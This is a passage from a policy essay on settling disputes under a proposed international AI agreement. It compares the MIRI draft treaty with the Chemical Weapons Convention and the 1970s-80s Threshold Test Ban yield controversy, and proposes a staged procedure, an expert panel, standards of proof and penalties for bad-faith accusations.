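The older text goes further by requiring the accused state to explain how its information resolves the doubt. If the state that asked is still dissatisfied, the Convention's council can demand more information and have a group of experts write a factual report. The state that asked can seek a special session of all the parties after 60 days without a solution, or sooner if the matter is urgent.

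An honest government could miss a five-day limit because the records often belong to a private company. American regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention give companies five working days to hand over information for the government's answer, which usually means a full calendar week. A hurried answer is also more likely to contain a mistake that an accuser can quote. It would be safer to require a short explanation within days and allow longer for the records.

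### Who can order an inspection

Both texts provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues modeled theirs on the Convention's but reversed the rule for starting one.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection | Any party | The Council, by consensus |
| Who can stop it | Three quarters of the council, within 12 hours | Any Council member |
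| Warning to the accused | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The director-general | Accuser and accused must both approve them |
| Annual limit | None in Article IX | 20 in each party's territory |
| Check on abusive requests | Review afterward, with possible costs | None specified |

The Convention's council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision. If both have seats, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

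Under the MIRI draft, an inspection requires consensus, so one refusal is enough to prevent it. Articles X and XI do not exclude the accused state from the decision, which means the United States and China could each veto a visit to their own territory. If Borland had such a veto, it could block an inspection whether the charge was true or false, and Aland could then describe the veto as an admission of guilt. The consensus rule would protect Borland's secrets from a pretextual inspection but would do little to protect its reputation.

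Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think that an agreement needs both the United States and China and that a small council can adapt faster. They also expect each country to reach its own conclusions. Article X gives both governments all the monitoring data, unfiltered. A government could use the data to check a suspicion before voicing it, or pick out the worst readings to support a pretextual accusation.

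The Convention's easier rule has not made states eager to request inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Even when a state has a legal right to inspect, using it can damage diplomatic relations.

### Force before a ruling

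Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. The party must have "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must try measures such as sanctions first.

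To prevent abuse, the draft bars states from using Article XII as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing broader military aims. A state that acts under the article must publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The Council reviews every action and can punish one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

These protections leave large gaps. The list of forbidden aims omits crippling a commercial rival, which may be the hardest motive to detect because a strike on chips would look the same whether it was meant to enforce the treaty or to hurt a competitor. The public statement does not have to include evidence. The state that acted may sit on the Council that reviews its conduct, and a review cannot restore a destroyed data center.

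The draft also does not specify how strong the evidence must be. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for force, but sets no standard of proof for the Council's finding of a violation, which can lead to sanctions or the loss of hardware. A single alarm might be considered credible because the detector is good, even if the chance of cheating is only 3% because cheating is rare.

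Scher and colleagues mention force openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because an explicit rule lets them limit the use of force. They hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it. They also believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Someone who shares that belief may reasonably accept weaker evidence for a strike than for an ordinary sanction, but a government that does not share it can use the same argument.

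The draft offers better protection against an accuser who wants an excuse to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and during that time it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, even if it has accused another state of a violation.

States have used force without waiting for a ruling under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's weapons program. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. In January 2023, international investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.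 Governments that saw an urgent threat were very unlikely to wait almost five years for that finding.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

The best precedent for settling a technical charge is the quarrel over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the accuser and the accused eventually tested the disputed measurements together. The treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Van Der Vink and Paine, the head of the American disarmament agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Richard Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. The Americans raised the figure to 150 because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on it.

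In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft recalls that he and the other negotiators wrote the treaty in five weeks. They knew that seismic readings would give only a rough estimate of an explosion's size, so they agreed to exchange geological data and the true yields of some past tests. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

The two countries were to exchange data only after both ratified the treaty, which took until 1990. From 1976 both governments promised to respect the limit anyway, but they lacked the data they needed to check each other's compliance.

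Seismologists convert the strength of a seismic wave into the size of an explosion with a formula of this kind:

M = A + B log *q* + bias

Here M is the measured magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from earlier explosions of known size. The Americans used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The last term corrects for the rock beneath the test site, since seismic waves traveled much better under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, than under Nevada.

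American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even so, the Air Force began applying the formula to Soviet tests in 1976 and reported yields well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. They chose one about half as large as the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. If the rock made a 100-kiloton explosion look like 300 kilotons, the full correction would divide the estimate by 3. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction would divide it by only the square root of 3. The corrected estimate would be 173 kilotons, so a legal test would still look like a violation.

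Critics of the Soviet Union objected to any correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a way for Carter to avoid confronting Moscow, and adds that within a year new Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The Alaskan explosion is strong evidence against the claim about Carter's motive, since the Americans knew its true size. A correction that was too small would explain the later test estimates.

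Charges of cheating also reached newspaper columnists through leaks. Ifft writes that scientists could not refute them, because the same data could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. From 1981 the US government formally accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the charges on a failure to allow for geology.

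Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that the American government was evenly divided in 1987. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, while the disarmament agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defense secretary did. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, says the disagreement was over the size of the geological correction. Ronald Reagan decided in favor of the charge.

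Congress's own research agency disagreed with him. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. A month later the director of the disarmament agency repeated the charge before a House committee. Asked why, he said the government considered a violation likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that Moscow was complying. This reversed the burden of proof, since it would make any state that an accuser could not monitor well a probable violator.

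### The joint experiments of 1988

At a summit in December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The second took place in Kazakhstan on September 14.

Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened indicated the explosion's size. Each side also recorded seismic waves, so the scientists could compare the two kinds of measurement.

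Van Der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The State Department insisted that the test was legal. It was probably right, since CORRTEX could be off by about 30%, but similar readings from Soviet tests had led to charges of cheating.

The experiments gave scientists an explosion of known size in Soviet rock, which helped them correct their readings of the seismic records from the previous decade's Soviet tests, though they could not re-measure the tests themselves. George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the cooperation with making ratification possible that year.

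People still disagree about how far the original charge was a pretext. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, alleges that the accusations were known to be false from the start. Hafemeister believes that officials politicized the 1987 decision in order to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete ban and because time spent on it would delay one. But the Air Force's reviewers had a sincere reason for caution, and the government withdrew the charge after better measurements. Some officials were probably mistaken and others opportunistic. Ifft says that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

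An AI panel could use the same method. Suppose Aland's detector flagged Borland's coding assistant in April. In May, the panel's engineers reattach the detector, and Borland runs the assistant at its April load, followed by a small training job that both sides have agreed on. If the detector flags the assistant again, April's alarm is very weak evidence of a violation. If it flags only the training job, Borland has more to explain. This test works only if Borland can show that the assistant's May workload matches April's, which is another reason to keep sealed records.

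Disputes over nuclear tests were easier to settle. Seismic waves crossed the border, so both governments had their own recordings of every disputed explosion, and each explosion took place at a declared site. The joint experiments could not help find a secret test elsewhere.

### Testing together before there is a treaty

Fourteen years passed between the first American readings and the end of the charge, and much of that delay came from postponing the exchange of data. The scientists who prepared the later, complete test ban began working together long before governments had agreed on any of its terms.

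The Group of Scientific Experts dates from a decision of July 22, 1976, according to a 1991 progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish scientist, chaired the group at the time of the report. According to a later report to the Conference, the group's members came from both sides of the Cold War and from countries as different as Peru, Pakistan and Japan.

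The Group tested its ideas in three large trials (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). In 1984 its members mainly exchanged measurements that national stations had taken from their recordings. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings as well. In 1995 they started a working prototype of the network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted a year later. Negotiators could therefore argue about a system that scientists from rival states had already tried out.

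Shared scientific work helps with a dispute only if it covers the quantity in dispute. American and Soviet scientists met in the Group throughout the quarrel over whether Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but the Group did not prevent that quarrel. Its task was to detect and identify seismic events, and it did not calibrate the Soviet test site for estimating yields.

Daley recommends an AI counterpart that works in short cycles, since twenty years would be far too long. It could start with unofficial exercises involving laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists. A useful first exercise would run the same training, inference and reinforcement learning jobs on Nvidia and Huawei chips and have each country's detectors try to tell the jobs apart. Both governments would then know the false-positive rates before either had an accusation to defend.

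### A procedure in five stages

An AI agreement could separate the technical question from the political one by requiring a dispute to go through five stages. The deadlines below are invented and count from the day of the first question. The last column applies to sites where both states already hold sealed records.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | What happens | Deadline | With sealed records |
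|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A named site, shipment or set of chips; dates; the suspicious sign | The accused state gives its explanation | Day 3 | Day 1 |
| Data exchange | A reason why the explanation is not enough | The accused supplies records; the accuser supplies raw readings, detector settings and any results that point to innocence | Day 14 | Day 3 |
| Joint technical test | Enough unexplained chip time, or enough missing chips, for a violation | The panel calibrates the detector on known jobs and checks records at random | Day 28 | Day 9 |
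| Finding | Test results, or a refusal to allow the test | The panel publishes its conclusion and any dissent | Day 35 | Day 11 |
| Political decision | The published finding | Governments close the case, add monitoring or impose penalties | Day 42 | Day 14 |

In the second stage, the accuser has duties too. If Washington and Moscow had followed such a rule in 1976, the Air Force would have had to show which geological correction it used, and the Soviet Union would have had to supply the yields of some past tests.

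The panel should not have to decide how trustworthy Borland is. It can report how many times more likely the evidence would be if Borland had cheated than if it had not, and each government can combine that figure with its own initial odds that Borland cheated. If governments still disagreed, everyone could see that they disagreed about Borland's character rather than the readings.

The agreement should then specify how sure governments must be before they act. It could allow extra monitoring when a violation is more likely than not, and require 95% confidence for sanctions or the loss of hardware. If a government put the chance of cheating at one in 1,000 before the dispute, reaching 95% would require evidence about 19,000 times more likely under cheating than under compliance. Detector alarms alone would seldom be that strong, but the discovery of a hidden room full of missing chips might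 be.

A procedure cannot compel Aland to accept the finding, but it can make Aland's conduct easier to judge, because other governments will know at which stage Aland stopped cooperating. Announcing a violation on day 2, before Borland's explanation is due, suggests bad faith, while an announcement on day 36, after three experts have dissented from a finding that cleared Borland, may be sincere.

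### When the cheat needs only days

These delays would help a party that really is cheating. Ten thousand chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. They could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁴ in 14 days, slightly more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 42 days. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

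Even the MIRI draft's five-day deadline would be too long, so shorter deadlines can't solve this, but a temporary restriction could. From the first day of a dispute, the accused site could keep serving customers but would have to limit traffic between its machines to a level too low for large training runs. The panel would lift the restriction as soon as the site's records showed that it had not violated the treaty.

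A state could abuse this power by making accusations in bad faith. If Aland made 20 accusations a year and each stopped training at one site for 14 days, Borland could lose 280 site-days of training annually. The agreement would therefore have to limit how many sites a state could restrict at once, perhaps to two. It could also make Aland pay for the lost time when an accusation had no reasonable basis. But at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, two weeks of 10,000 chips would come to about $6.7 million, which is too little to deter a major power, so the limit on sites matters more.

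A restriction also does nothing about a hidden site, because Aland can't name a building to restrict. In that case, the cheat does gain from delay. The best protection is a compute threshold well below the level that the parties consider dangerous, so that one undetected run does not decide the race.

Some governments will still refuse to wait. The agreement could require a state that acts early to deposit its evidence with the panel first, sealed by a cryptographic commitment. The panel could later open the deposit and judge what the state knew when it acted. This would stop an attacker from assembling its reasons afterward, though it would not save the data center.

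### Who sits on the panel

Two states can settle disputes between themselves, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts met in private and decided by consensus. It resolved the disputes that arose under the first treaty. New START's commission stopped meeting after October 2021 as relations worsened, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A body that needs both governments' consent is therefore likely to fail when a government that is cheating or making an accusation wants it to.

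Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. States inspected each other directly in 95% of the bilateral cases, while multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. The researchers favor an institution for AI, partly because governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. But they warn that it would struggle to hire, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

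For Aland and Borland, a mixed panel of nine might work. Each state would appoint three experts, and the two states would jointly choose three more from other countries. They would do this when the agreement took effect, so that neither could delay a case by rejecting names. A finding would need six votes, so Aland's experts could not find Borland in violation without the support of at least three others, and Borland's experts could not block a finding that the other six supported.

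Experts can be biased even when nobody tells them what to conclude. Van Der Vink and Paine argue that the American agencies responsible for judging whether nuclear test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits. A panel judging AI disputes would face a similar problem if its members came from laboratories that would profit from a rival's suspension. Members should at least disclose such interests and recuse themselves when the accused site belongs to a competitor.

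The panel should publish dissents and the reasons for them. If the American government had announced in 1987 that its agencies were split three to three over one geological figure, outsiders would have known what to test. Dissents also let experts contradict their own governments. Seismologists working for Britain, a close American ally, calculated lower Soviet yields than the Americans did. Ifft writes that specialists eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate.

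Experts can also abuse dissent. Borland's three, for example, might reject every finding against Borland. For a dissent to carry weight, the dissenter should identify the measurement or assumption they reject and say what result would change their mind, so that readers can tell a technical objection from a vote cast out of loyalty.

### What an unfounded charge should cost

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to avoid unfounded inspection requests. After a challenge inspection, its council considers whether the accusing state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost. The MIRI draft lets parties complain about the misuse of force but contains no penalty for a baseless accusation.

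The bill for an inspection would hardly trouble a large state, but a public finding of bad faith could matter more. In the earlier example, an accuser gained 10 from a charge and lost 40 if someone refuted it, or only 15 if it could claim an honest mistake. If the chance of refutation is 0.6, an accuser with that excuse still gains 1 on average. If the panel's finding removes the excuse, the accuser loses 14 on average.

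Penalties could also silence honest accusers, who are often unsure. Suppose Aland thinks there is a 20% chance that Borland has cheated, and that exposing a violation would be worth 10. Raising the suspicion is then worth 2 on average. If the agreement fines Aland 5 whenever a suspicion proves wrong, the expected fine is 4, so Aland will keep quiet. If it fines only accusations made in bad faith, and the panel wrongly finds bad faith in one honest case out of 50, the expected fine falls to less than 0.1.

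The agreement should therefore leave the first two stages free of penalties and never punish a charge just because it failed. It could reserve penalties for conduct that the panel can prove, such as forging evidence, withholding results that pointed to innocence, or repeating a rejected charge without new evidence. A finding of bad faith should need more votes than an ordinary one, perhaps eight of the nine, because a state that had violated the treaty would have a strong reason to seek such a finding against its accuser. The penalty could be the loss of some of next year's inspection requests, though never all of them, since a state with a record of false alarms may still discover a real violation.

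Fear of retaliation would deter some honest accusers even without formal penalties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, under which an unusual reading would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. This would also prevent a bad-faith accuser from choosing when to act. But the parties would have to agree on the trigger in advance and accept its false alarms, and it would work only at sites the instruments already covered. A government would still have to raise any suspicion about an unknown site.
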